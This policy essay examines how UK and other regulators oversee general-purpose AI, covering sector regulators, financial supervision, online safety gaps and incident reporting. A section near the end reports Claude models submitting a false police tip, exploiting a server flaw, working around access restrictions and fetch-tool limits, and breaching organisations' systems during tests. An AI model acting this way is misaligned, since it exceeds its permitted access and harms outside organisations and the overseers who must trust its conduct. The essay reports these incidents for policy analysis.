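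In June 2026 ministers cited newer funding through an AI capability fund and for an MHRA project that will use AI to analyse how heart patients' medicines interact. The project should help the MHRA assess medicines, but using AI in its own work does not necessarily teach a regulator how to test a frontier model. In the newest parliamentary assessment, from November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills. The 2026 letters omit the earlier request that each regulator compare its skills with its needs, so the yearly reports may not show whether the skills gap is closing.

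### The case for regulating at the point of use

In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, government minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them, because AI is a general-purpose technology with many applications (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She added that a single AI regulator for legal services would risk duplicating existing bodies and creating uncertainty.

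The UK has good reason to rely on existing regulators, because a new AI regulator would have to learn medicine, banking and aviation from scratch or keep consulting the bodies that already know them. The EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom told MPs and peers that they preferred a stronger coordinating body to one super-regulator, though they had an interest in not being replaced.

Lord Harper, a Conservative who had served in the previous government, agreed that existing regulators should apply the principles, but he wanted a short law obliging them to do so, balanced against their duties on growth. He asked why Labour had dropped its earlier commitment to legislate. Lloyd replied that regulators understand their sectors, including consumer risks and competition, and that laws such as the Online Safety Act and data protection law already apply to AI. That supports using sector regulators, but it does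 not explain the change of policy. Regulators understood their sectors just as well when Labour promised a law, and Harper's proposal would have left the same regulators in charge.

Two assessments of the 2023 white paper accept part of the government's case but still find the system weak. In one, published in *Internet Policy Review* in 2023, Huw Roberts and colleagues argued that a sector-led approach could produce rules well suited to their context. They feared that central government would undermine this approach by promoting innovation through weaker checks. They also pointed to tensions with the devolved nations and the influence of decisions made abroad, particularly in the EU. The 2026 letters and the planned growth duty fit the first fear but do not yet confirm it, because a regulator can publish a plan for growth and still enforce its rules as strictly as before. Enforcement figures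 over the next few years would be better evidence.

*Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, identified a more basic problem: large parts of the economy have no regulator that could apply the principles fully. Nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment, for instance, while a patchwork of bodies covers policing and education. This objection is powerful because it holds even if the government is right that AI should be regulated at the point of use. The institute recommended a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles. That duty would not create the missing regulators, however, so Harper's short law would meet only part of the objection.

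### The 2024 case for binding duties on developers

The UK government, which designed the system, made the strongest official argument against relying on regulation at the point of use alone. Its 2024 response still held that regulating use was more effective for the large majority of AI systems, but it made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose" models. It said that these models presented some of the greatest potential risk, yet existing regulation covered them least and their developers had the least clear legal responsibilities. The government's press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, listed the case for binding requirements on these developers among its three main points.

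The response illustrates the problem with an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a tool for shortlisting job applicants from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies. Quantum Talent built the tool on a powerful model that a developer outside the UK had trained on biased employment data. When a rejected applicant, Ms Smith, brings a discrimination claim, the law will usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, and Quantum Talent only in limited circumstances. It may not apply to the foreign developer. Ms Smith may get compensation, but the biased model stays in every other product built on it, and the developer, the only company able to correct it, has little legal reason to do so.

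A year earlier, the white paper's recruitment example had traced the problem only as far as the company selling the software. The response traced it to the model, conceding that the cause can go unaddressed even with a working statute and a willing regulator. It added that deployers may be badly placed to spot or reduce such risks, and that competition to release more capable models could weaken companies' voluntary commitments.

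The response also sketched possible duties for a small number of developers, which the government would identify by the computing power used in training and by tests of what a model can do. The thresholds would change as the technology did. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks, meet standards of corporate governance, and act against misuse or unfair bias before or after training. The response did not settle who would enforce the duties or whether the government should ever be able to pause a model's development.

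The government was not ready to legislate. It argued that early rules might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. It would act only if existing measures and legal powers were inadequate and ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments. Ministers would also need to have found rules that reduced the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

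The condition about voluntary commitments is hard to test. To know whether a company is keeping its safety promises, ministers need information from the company, and a voluntary system lets the company decide how much to share. In May 2024, three months after the response, the Commons science committee raised concerns that some developers had not given the AI Safety Institute (now AISI) access to their models before release. Wired-Gov reports that the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused and publish their reasons.

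## When does a non-binding principle have force?

A firm may follow a non-binding principle if the body behind it has some other power over the firm. Banks are the clearest case, because they need a supervisor's permission to trade and deal with that supervisor all the time. If non-binding guidance on AI works anywhere, it should work in finance. The UK evidence suggests that supervisors can strongly influence how banks use AI and defend themselves against it, but have very little influence over how developers build and release models.

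### What twenty jurisdictions have put in writing

The broadest comparison is the working paper by Schwab and colleagues, which covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each one for laws, bills, guidance and national strategies. To qualify, a document had to either define general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or contain rules on risks specific to these models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Documents other than national strategies also had to direct somebody to do something, which ruled out mere lists of good practice. The researchers also excluded defence, court judgments and most voluntary commitments by companies.

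The researchers collected every provision in each document on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibitions and the means of detecting a breach, and reporting serious incidents. They usually counted each section as one provision. For each provision, they recorded who had to act, how firm the wording was and whether the document was binding law. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus models to suggest many of the entries, and a researcher checked each suggestion against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

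The search returned 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Of these provisions, 85 (22 per cent) were in binding law, and more than half of those 85 came from the EU and Brazil. Roughly half the jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

Twenty-five of the documents covered a single sector, such as finance, elections or health, and contained 97 of the provisions. Only four of these provisions called for an evaluation of the general-purpose model itself. Three came from Singapore's health authorities and one from the UK's competition regulator, and none was enforceable. Every enforceable sectoral provision applied to systems already running inside a supervised organisation. This may reflect the regulators' remits, which rarely include model developers, more than any lack of technical knowledge.

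These figures describe only the content of the texts, since Schwab and colleagues did not observe whether firms complied or authorities acted. They also counted trivial and important sections equally. They chose jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. In their summary, they write that only the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but in the detailed findings they list a second, in Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The detailed finding is probably more reliable because it cites the specific article.

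### The UK, Japan, Korea and Singapore

Four of the jurisdictions have taken quite different approaches to the same problem.

| | Documents | Provisions | Binding law | Main pressure on firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 16 | 44 | 12 provisions, none on model developers | Existing regulators' hold over the firms they oversee |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | None | The wish to sell to government, and a habit of following ministries |
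| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 provisions, some reaching developers | A legal duty |
| Singapore | 13 | 27 | Some, but no duty on developers to test models | The usefulness of the published tests |

All 12 of the UK's binding provisions come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. For frontier models, the government relies on AISI's voluntary tests.

Japan uses its purchasing power to set testing requirements for generative AI. Under a 2026 guideline on government purchases, officials use check sheets to tell suppliers what testing is required, with one check before release and another after any major update. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government, but an expert told the researchers that Japanese firms take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of telecommunications firms, which understood which suppliers the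 government wanted them to avoid even though the guidance named none. If the expert is right, counting only binding laws understates the strength of Japan's system. But this is one person's account, and foreign AI developers may not respond to guidance in the same way.

South Korea passed its Framework Act in 2025 and filled in the details by decree in 2026. The strictest class covers models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and also meet tests of how advanced they are and how severe their risks could be. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore be in the EU's class but not in Korea's. The Korean Act also doesn't list catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control, so a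 developer could assess its model's effects on infrastructure and public health without looking for the most dangerous capabilities.

Singapore publishes testing methods and lets companies decide whether to use them. Its AI Verify toolkit is one of very few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks to try on a system. The government has also committed to testing frontier models itself. Good free tests should help a developer that wants to find faults but lacks a method, though they do nothing about one that would rather release its model quickly.

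Of the four, only Korea has made it unlawful for a developer to skip an evaluation. In the other three, a developer's cooperation depends on what it wants from the government, and a frontier developer with customers worldwide may want little.

### Why a bank follows guidance

Schwab and colleagues found five documents on AI in financial services, containing 21 provisions. None creates a statutory duty, but the researchers classed 15 of the provisions as "enforceable soft law". They explain that a financial supervisor already has the firms on its register, talks to them routinely and has a mandate to prevent the harm the guidance addresses. A firm that ignores the guidance can expect questions at the next meeting. According to an expert reviewer, a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence.

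The figure of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers counted a "should" as enforceable if the body that wrote it had enforcement powers, and financial supervisors almost always have them. India's document scored zero because an advisory committee wrote it. The count therefore reflects the supervisors' powers and does not show whether banks obeyed. Showing that would require evidence that banks changed their practices after new guidance, preferably compared with similar firms that had no supervisor.

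In the interviews, an expert on Chile said the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. This is again a single account, and other pressures may have contributed, but it suggests that guidance can sometimes work outside banking, at least when compliance is as easy as adding a line of text to a chatbot.

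The explanation is still plausible, and it also implies that guidance will fail where companies don't meet regularly with a regulator. British recruitment has no comprehensive regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out, so a company selling software that shortlists applicants has no regular supervisory meeting at which to explain itself.

### The UK statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience

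One of the five financial documents is a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber attacks that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Bank of England and Treasury issued on 15 May 2026. They judged that current frontier models could do more than a skilled human attacker, and do it faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale.

The authorities set out what banks, insurers and other regulated firms should do about this. Boards should understand the risk well enough to direct the firm's response, and budgets should reflect the risk, particularly where a firm runs systems that their makers no longer support. Firms should be able to find, rank and fix large numbers of security flaws quickly, using automation where appropriate. They should know which outside software they depend on, including open-source software, and be ready to repair flaws that suppliers report. They should also limit what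 an intruder could reach and be able to recover quickly after an attack.

In a footnote, the authorities wrote that the note was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Even so, the law firm Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) described it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing rules.

Both descriptions can be right. Suppose a bank usually takes three weeks to repair a known security flaw, and attackers using AI now exploit such flaws within days. Before May, the bank might have argued that three weeks was normal in the industry. The statement did not change the bank's legal duty, but the bank can now hardly argue that nobody had told it attacks were getting faster.

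The duty itself comes from binding rules on operational resilience, which require firms to keep their important services running through serious disruption. A bank, for example, must decide how long its payments could be down before customers suffered intolerable harm, and show that it can stay within that limit. Because the statement interprets these rules, it is a poor example of a voluntary principle acquiring force by itself. A principle of fairness similarly has effect when the Equality Act backs it.

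### What can supervisors do to a bank that ignores it?

Ignoring the statement is not an offence, so supervisors would have to show that the bank had broken an underlying rule. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can investigate by demanding documents or making the bank pay for a report by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. If they find a breach, they can publicly criticise the bank, fine it, restrict its business or, in an extreme case, withdraw its permission to operate.

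Regulators can also pursue individual managers. In December 2022, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB £48.65 million after a botched move to a new IT system locked customers out of their accounts. The PRA later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise a supplier. The case did not involve AI, but it concerned the kind of failure the 2026 statement warns about, and it gives managers a personal reason to read such statements. It also shows that enforcement can be slow. The first fine came more than four years after the IT failure in April 2018, while AI developers release new models every few months.

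Most supervision happens long before a fine, through questions and requests for evidence. The FCA does not intend to write AI-specific rules, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). It expects firms to manage AI under existing frameworks and to be able to show how their governance works in practice. On 14 May it invited views on what good practice looks like.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were doing too little about the risks of AI. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* records that more than 75 per cent of UK financial firms were using AI by then. The committee wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how much assurance a senior manager should have before relying on it. The second request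 matters because supervisors can penalise a manager for failing to take reasonable steps, but it is hard to define reasonable steps when nobody at the firm can inspect the model.

The committee also recommended AI stress tests, in which firms work through how they would cope with a shock caused by AI. The Bank and the FCA ran none at the time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury replied that existing rules already required firms to manage these risks, as summarised in April in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

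The Treasury was right about the rules, but a general duty to manage risk leaves each bank to decide what managing AI well involves. Banks could set up committees and write policies that satisfy a supervisor without changing much, as employers did with their grievance procedures under US civil rights law. Stress tests would make this harder, because a bank would have to show that its plans worked.

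Even perfect compliance with the statement would not address the attacker's model, which the authorities treat as an outside threat. A bank can repair its software faster, but it cannot make the model less capable or ask its developer to delay the release.

### The critical third parties regime

Financial supervisors have one legal route to technology companies. Many banks depend on the same few suppliers, so one fault can affect them all at once. City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks* mentions an Amazon Web Services outage that disrupted Lloyds and Halifax. Each bank can check its own contract with Amazon, but no bank is responsible for the combined risk.

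The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier to the financial sector as a "critical third party" (HM Treasury, 2024). The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then set and enforce rules for the supplier, demand information and investigate. The Treasury normally acts on a recommendation from the regulators and consults the supplier before deciding. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes a designation process of about six months, though the deadlines are not fixed.

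The regime's rules were ready in 2024, but the Treasury had still not designated anyone when the Treasury Committee reported in January 2026. The committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July. *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (Treasury, 2026) lists the companies as Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. Five more followed on 17 November, as reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). These were BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment software, market data and payments.

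The regime covers cloud companies but not AI developers as such. Google, Microsoft and Amazon build AI models, but the Treasury designated them as cloud providers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine designated companies.

There is a reasonable case for adding AI model suppliers to the firms the UK has designated as critical to its financial system. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which found AI from outside suppliers in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, roughly those that matter most to a firm. Cambridge Judge Business School's international survey, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 76 per cent of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent Google's and 35 per cent Anthropic's. Heavy use does not prove that a failure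 would be dangerous, because a bank may be able to switch models or do without one for a day. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* notes that from 2027 firms will have to give regulators more detail about the suppliers they rely on. This should make it easier to judge which models the sector could not do without.

The Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as the sector used more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The law doesn't limit the number of designations, though the Treasury expects it to remain small.

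If the Treasury designated OpenAI, the company would have to follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles that bind financial firms. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists more specific requirements that regulators can impose. A supplier may have to test how it would cope with set scenarios, assess its own compliance, accept a review by a skilled person, and report incidents in stages to the regulators and the firms affected. As a last resort, the regulators can bar a supplier from serving financial firms. Britain would then have imposed binding duties on a frontier developer without passing a new AI law.

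Those duties would be narrow. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that designation is not the same as authorisation, and that oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to UK financial firms. Regulators would ask whether banks could keep using the model if a data centre failed or an attacker broke in. They would have no reason under this regime to ask whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen, so a model that gave such help to anyone who asked could still pass as long as the banks' service stayed available and secure.

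### Which of the six duties can a financial supervisor enforce?

The supervisors' powers cover some of the six safety duties well and others hardly at all. The middle column below shows what the Treasury could add by designating a developer.

| Duty | What supervisors can enforce on a bank | What designating the developer could add | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess dangerous capabilities before release | Nothing | Nothing directly | The whole duty |
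| Let outsiders check | Reviews of the bank's systems and controls | Reviews of how resilient the service to finance is | Access for people testing what the model can do |
| Keep the model secure | Security of the bank's systems and its links to suppliers | Security of the service that banks use | Preventing theft of the model and containing it during tests |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents that affect the bank's services | Disruption to services that banks use | Harm in other sectors and faults found in testing |
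| Stop or withdraw an unsafe model | The bank's own use of it | Supply to financial firms, as a last resort | The decision to release it, and withdrawal everywhere else |
| Fit each use to its setting | Nearly the whole duty | Little | Telling customers about the model's limits |

Supervisors are best able to enforce the duty to make sure each use of a model suits its setting. If a bank's model rejects sound loan applications or gives customers bad advice, the supervisor can examine the bank's records, question the manager responsible and make the bank stop using the model. The bank's staff know this in advance, so guidance alone may be enough to make them check that the model suits its use. Supervisors have much less power to stop a model's use altogether, because the developer loses only one customer when one bank is ordered to stop.

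The supervisors cannot assess dangerous capabilities before release, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wants governments to do more of this work. At the end of August 2026, he warned the G20 group of large economies that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). A month later, he called on governments to step up their testing of frontier models before companies launch them (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*).

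## What do sector regulators miss when one model serves every sector?

Financial supervisors can correct how a bank uses a model, and medicines and aviation regulators can do much the same in their fields. This works when a regulator is responsible for the product, the company behind it and the harm it causes, but general-purpose AI often has no such regulator. A year before ChatGPT appeared, Farmer and Parker (2021) warned in *Regulate to innovate*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that AI systems often straddle regulators' remits or fall between them.

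### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The Act, which Ofcom enforces, covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published in November, found that two-thirds of adults now use chatbots too, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

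Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how it works. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that answers a child's question from its training alone may therefore be unregulated, while one that looks up the answer online is covered as a search service. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, much of the chatbot's output falls outside it. Ofcom generally cannot act on an image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service.

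Ofcom set this out because of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In early January, people were reportedly using Grok's account on the social network X to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could investigate X because social networks have a legal duty to reduce the risk of illegal images spreading among their users and to take them down.

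Grok is also available as a separate service, where a person can make such an image without posting it. Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images there. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rule that services publishing pornography must check users' ages, which may stop children from seeing an image but doesn't protect the person shown in it.

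Other laws filled part of this gap. It was already a crime to possess a sexual image of a child or to share an intimate image of anyone without consent. From 6 February, it also became illegal to create or request an intimate image without consent. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes further offences, passed in April, that target AI tools for generating intimate images or child sexual abuse material and apply to companies as well as individuals. The ICO also opened an investigation into X and xAI, covering the development of Grok as well as its deployment.

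The ICO's investigation shows that existing regulators can sometimes investigate a model's developer. Data protection law applies across the economy, so the ICO can ask how xAI built the model and which safeguards it included. But it can ask only because the images involve personal data. If Grok had given someone instructions for a nerve agent, the ICO would have had little to investigate.

The government accepted that there was a gap. In their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), two ministers wrote in March that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI, and that services that drew only on their own model and offered no way to share content were unregulated. Parliament responded with section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services by regulation. Ministers can use these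 regulations to impose duties on providers based outside the UK and let Ofcom fine them.

Section 248 has been in force since April, but it places no duty on any chatbot company until ministers use it. They must report progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have presented draft regulations by then. In October, *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), still described the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. The EU has moved faster, and ChatGPT faces tougher rules under the EU's own online safety law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

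The new power is broader than was needed to deal with the Grok affair. It covers illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or assist "priority offences", which include terrorism. Ministers could therefore make a chatbot company assess whether its product might help a terrorist, which would put a small part of the duty to assess dangerous capabilities into British law. But the power would apply to internet services, and a model still in a developer's test environment may not count as one. It also concerns only crime, so it would not cover a chatbot that harms a lonely teenager in legal ways.

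### Medical advice from a product that is not a medical device

The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 treat software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends people to use it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, judges that intention from the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising. In March 2023 the MHRA said that a language model probably counts as a medical device if its developer adapts it for medicine or promotes it for medical use, but that a general-purpose model probably does not, provided its developer makes no medical claims.

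Suppose a man with chest pain describes his symptoms to a hospital's triage software and then, at home, to a general chatbot built on the same model. Both tell him it is probably indigestion. The company that sells the triage software must have evidence that the software is safe and must report serious incidents to the MHRA. The company behind the chatbot has neither duty under these rules, although the chatbot's answer is more dangerous because no clinician will check it.

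Companies can stay on the unregulated side of this line through how they describe their products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it invited users to connect their medical records but said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI did not offer the service in Britain at first, so the MHRA did not have to decide whether the disclaimer was enough. The invitation to connect records would have given the MHRA a reason to doubt the disclaimer, because a regulator can consider everything a company says about its product. An ordinary chatbot that answers health questions among thousands of other subjects gives a regulator much less evidence of a medical purpose.

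Regulators have good reason to rely on the maker's stated purpose. People look up symptoms in search engines and encyclopaedias, and it would be absurd to make every encyclopaedia prove its safety in a clinical trial. Before it launches a product, a company also needs to know which rules apply, and it cannot foresee every use. But a developer with millions of users can see that many of them ask about their health, and it can measure how good the answers are, so it can expect medical use even if that is not the stated purpose.

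Another test, from British product safety law, is whether a product is safe in any use its maker could reasonably foresee. Applying that test to chatbots would remove the advantage of a carefully worded disclaimer, but it would also raise the same problem in every other field, since people foreseeably ask chatbots about debts, tenancies and electrical wiring. The MHRA could set a standard for medical answers, but a developer would then face a separate standard from each regulator for one product, and might reasonably prefer to deal with one body.

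### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A model can also affect a sector where nobody has deployed it. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. Nobody forwarded the tip to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

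The tip did little practical harm, but it is hard to say which regulator would have been responsible if it had wasted a week of detectives' time or sent them after an innocent person. The Philadelphia police had not bought Claude for this purpose, and Anthropic was not trying to sell it to them, so there was no deployment to regulate. A regulator that inspected the AI tools the police use would have found nothing wrong with them. The British offence of wasting police time would also be hard to apply, because it requires a person to knowingly make a false report, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known about the tip when the model sent it.

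The tip was one of several such cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

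Anthropic investigated these cases and published them, which is more than British law would have required. It also decided which cases to include, when to tell the people affected and how much detail to give. It left out the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is sensible, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the impact really was minimal.

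Because the test used random pages, the next form could have belonged to a hospital or a bank. Each organization would have received one strange message and probably deleted it. The health and financial regulators would have had no reason to consult each other, and neither would have known that an AI model was involved.

### Incidents that nobody adds up

The more serious cybersecurity incidents followed a similar pattern. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems between April and July 2026, during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. The report is an AI-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and does not represent the OECD's official view. Each organisation could at best have noticed the break-in to its own systems, while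 Anthropic was best placed to see that all three had a common cause.

A public authority could make the same connection if it received the reports. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions for rules that would get those reports to an authority. They say an enforceable reporting duty needs four parts: a body that receives the report, a definition of the harm that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting, and in 78 other cases they looked for a provision and confirmed that there was none. Only three of the 27 set both a deadline and a consequence, and nineteen mention no consequence. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, though EU law covers two of these, France and Germany.

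The UK has two of the 27, and the one that concerns developers is part of a non-binding template for evaluations. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU currently requires any developer to report serious AI incidents.

Eight of the provisions send AI incidents through a channel built for something else, such as cyber attacks, data breaches or financial crime. This saves time and money, but the channel's old definition of an incident still applies. If a model tells a thousand people the wrong dose of a medicine, no service goes down, no personal data leaks and no suspicious payment takes place, so a duty to report those events would not apply.

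None of the 27 provisions requires anyone to combine reports across developers or compare them across models. Each developer reports on its own model, and each deployer on its own use of one. One provision calls for a supervisor to understand the overall range of models its firms use, but it covers a single sector and relies on voluntary reports. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no body in any of the jurisdictions is responsible for noticing when the same failure appears in several models or when several products harm the same group of people. They also cite earlier research that found the same omission in California's law on frontier AI and in the EU AI Act, neither of which has a mechanism for combining related incidents that are each too small to report.

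Officials may still call each other informally when something looks odd, and a survey of written rules would not have recorded those calls. But an official has to think their own few reports are worth mentioning, and often they will not seem to be.

In a hypothetical case, ten regulators each receive eight reports over three months of an AI product giving people dangerously wrong instructions. The health regulator's reports are about medicines, the energy regulator's are about boilers, the financial regulator's are about pension transfers, and so on. Each regulator opens an investigation only when it has 20 reports of the same kind, so none of them investigates. Together they hold 80 reports about a fault in one model, four times as many as any one of them would need to act.

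A threshold of 20 can be reasonable for a single regulator. Suppose each of the ten regulators normally receives five such reports in three months, from a mixture of unrelated causes. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, a regulator will receive eight or more by chance about 13 per cent of the time, so investigating every such cluster would waste a lot of effort. The ten together normally receive 50, and would receive 80 or more by chance less than once in 10,000 such periods. Somebody holding all the reports would therefore have very little doubt that something had changed, even though each regulator's eight reports could easily be a coincidence.

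Lowering each regulator's threshold to eight would be a poor substitute for pooling. The ten regulators would then start more than one false investigation every three months on average, and each would still look for the cause in its own sector.

### Why a shared model makes failures coincide

Sharing a model also makes firms more likely to fail together. If *n* firms use independent systems, each with a probability *p* of failing on a given day, the probability that all of them fail that day is *p<sup>n</sup>*. If they all depend on one model, and a fault in it stops them all, the probability is *p*. The expected number of failures is *n* × *p* in both cases.

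The table gives the results for five hospitals whose triage systems each fail on 1 per cent of days. The figures are invented, and the failure rate is much higher than a hospital would accept.

| | Five independent systems | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular hospital's system fails on a given day | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected number of failures in 100 days | 5 | 5 |
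| Chance that at least one hospital's system fails on a given day | About 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all five fail on the same day | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

If five hospitals use independent systems, their failures will usually fall on different days, and a hospital in trouble can send patients to its neighbours. A shared fault will cause fewer bad days, but on each of them all five hospitals will be in trouble at once and unable to take each other's patients.

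An inspector who visits one hospital cannot see the difference. The hospital's failure rate is 1 per cent in both cases, its records look the same, and its staff may have done everything its regulator asked. To discover the risk, somebody has to know which model the other four hospitals use. The same is true across sectors, where the inspectors work for different regulators and the failure might affect hospitals, banks and emergency call centres at the same time. The UK's regime for critical third parties was designed for this kind of shared dependence, but only in finance.

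Real systems lie between the two columns. Hospitals using the same model may run it on different computers, give it different instructions and keep different backups, so many of their failures will be separate. But even if only a tenth of each hospital's failures came from the common model, all five would fail together about once in 1,000 days, ten million times as often as if their systems were fully independent.

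Hospitals can still have good reason to share a model, since a large developer may build a much more reliable one than five hospitals could build separately. If sharing reduced each hospital's failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, patients would experience a tenth as many failures, and most hospitals would rightly accept that. The regulator would need to make sure that hospitals can still treat patients on the day the model fails, which requires the hospitals to plan together.

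The calculation also applies to faults that are less noticeable than an outage. If a model consistently underestimates a dangerous drug interaction, every hospital that relies on it may make the same mistake, and a patient who seeks a second opinion elsewhere may get the same wrong answer. Agreement between two sources is much weaker evidence when both use the same model, but people normally trust an answer more when a second source confirms it.

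### What regulators would need in order to pool reports

Supporters of the UK's approach can reasonably reply that none of this requires a new AI regulator, because the existing regulators can share what they know. In the invented example, ten officials with a shared spreadsheet could have spotted the fault. Farmer and Parker recommended formal arrangements for sharing intelligence between regulators, and Britain already has a forum for digital regulators and has planned a central team to watch for risks that cross sectors. There is also a working precedent within finance, where, as Schwab and colleagues point out, rules on operational resilience make firms combine their incidents to look for common root causes.

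The spreadsheet would need a column for the model's name and version, which would be hard to fill in. A hospital buys triage software from a supplier, which may rent the model from a developer and switch to a newer version without telling anyone. The hospital can report that the software gave bad advice, but it often will not know which model produced it. Suppliers would have to tell their customers which model and version they use, and record which version was running on each day. Otherwise the 80 reports would look like ten unrelated problems with boilers, pensions and medicines.

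Regulators would also have to agree on what to report. Each could keep its existing channel and add a category for AI, as Israel's money laundering authority has done. It tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, so its staff can find those reports later. A common definition should include near misses, such as a wrong dose that a nurse catches in time, because they reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. No provision in the survey requires anyone to report a near miss. Firms will be reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to a body that can fine them, so India's guidelines propose a national database where reports carry no threat of a penalty.

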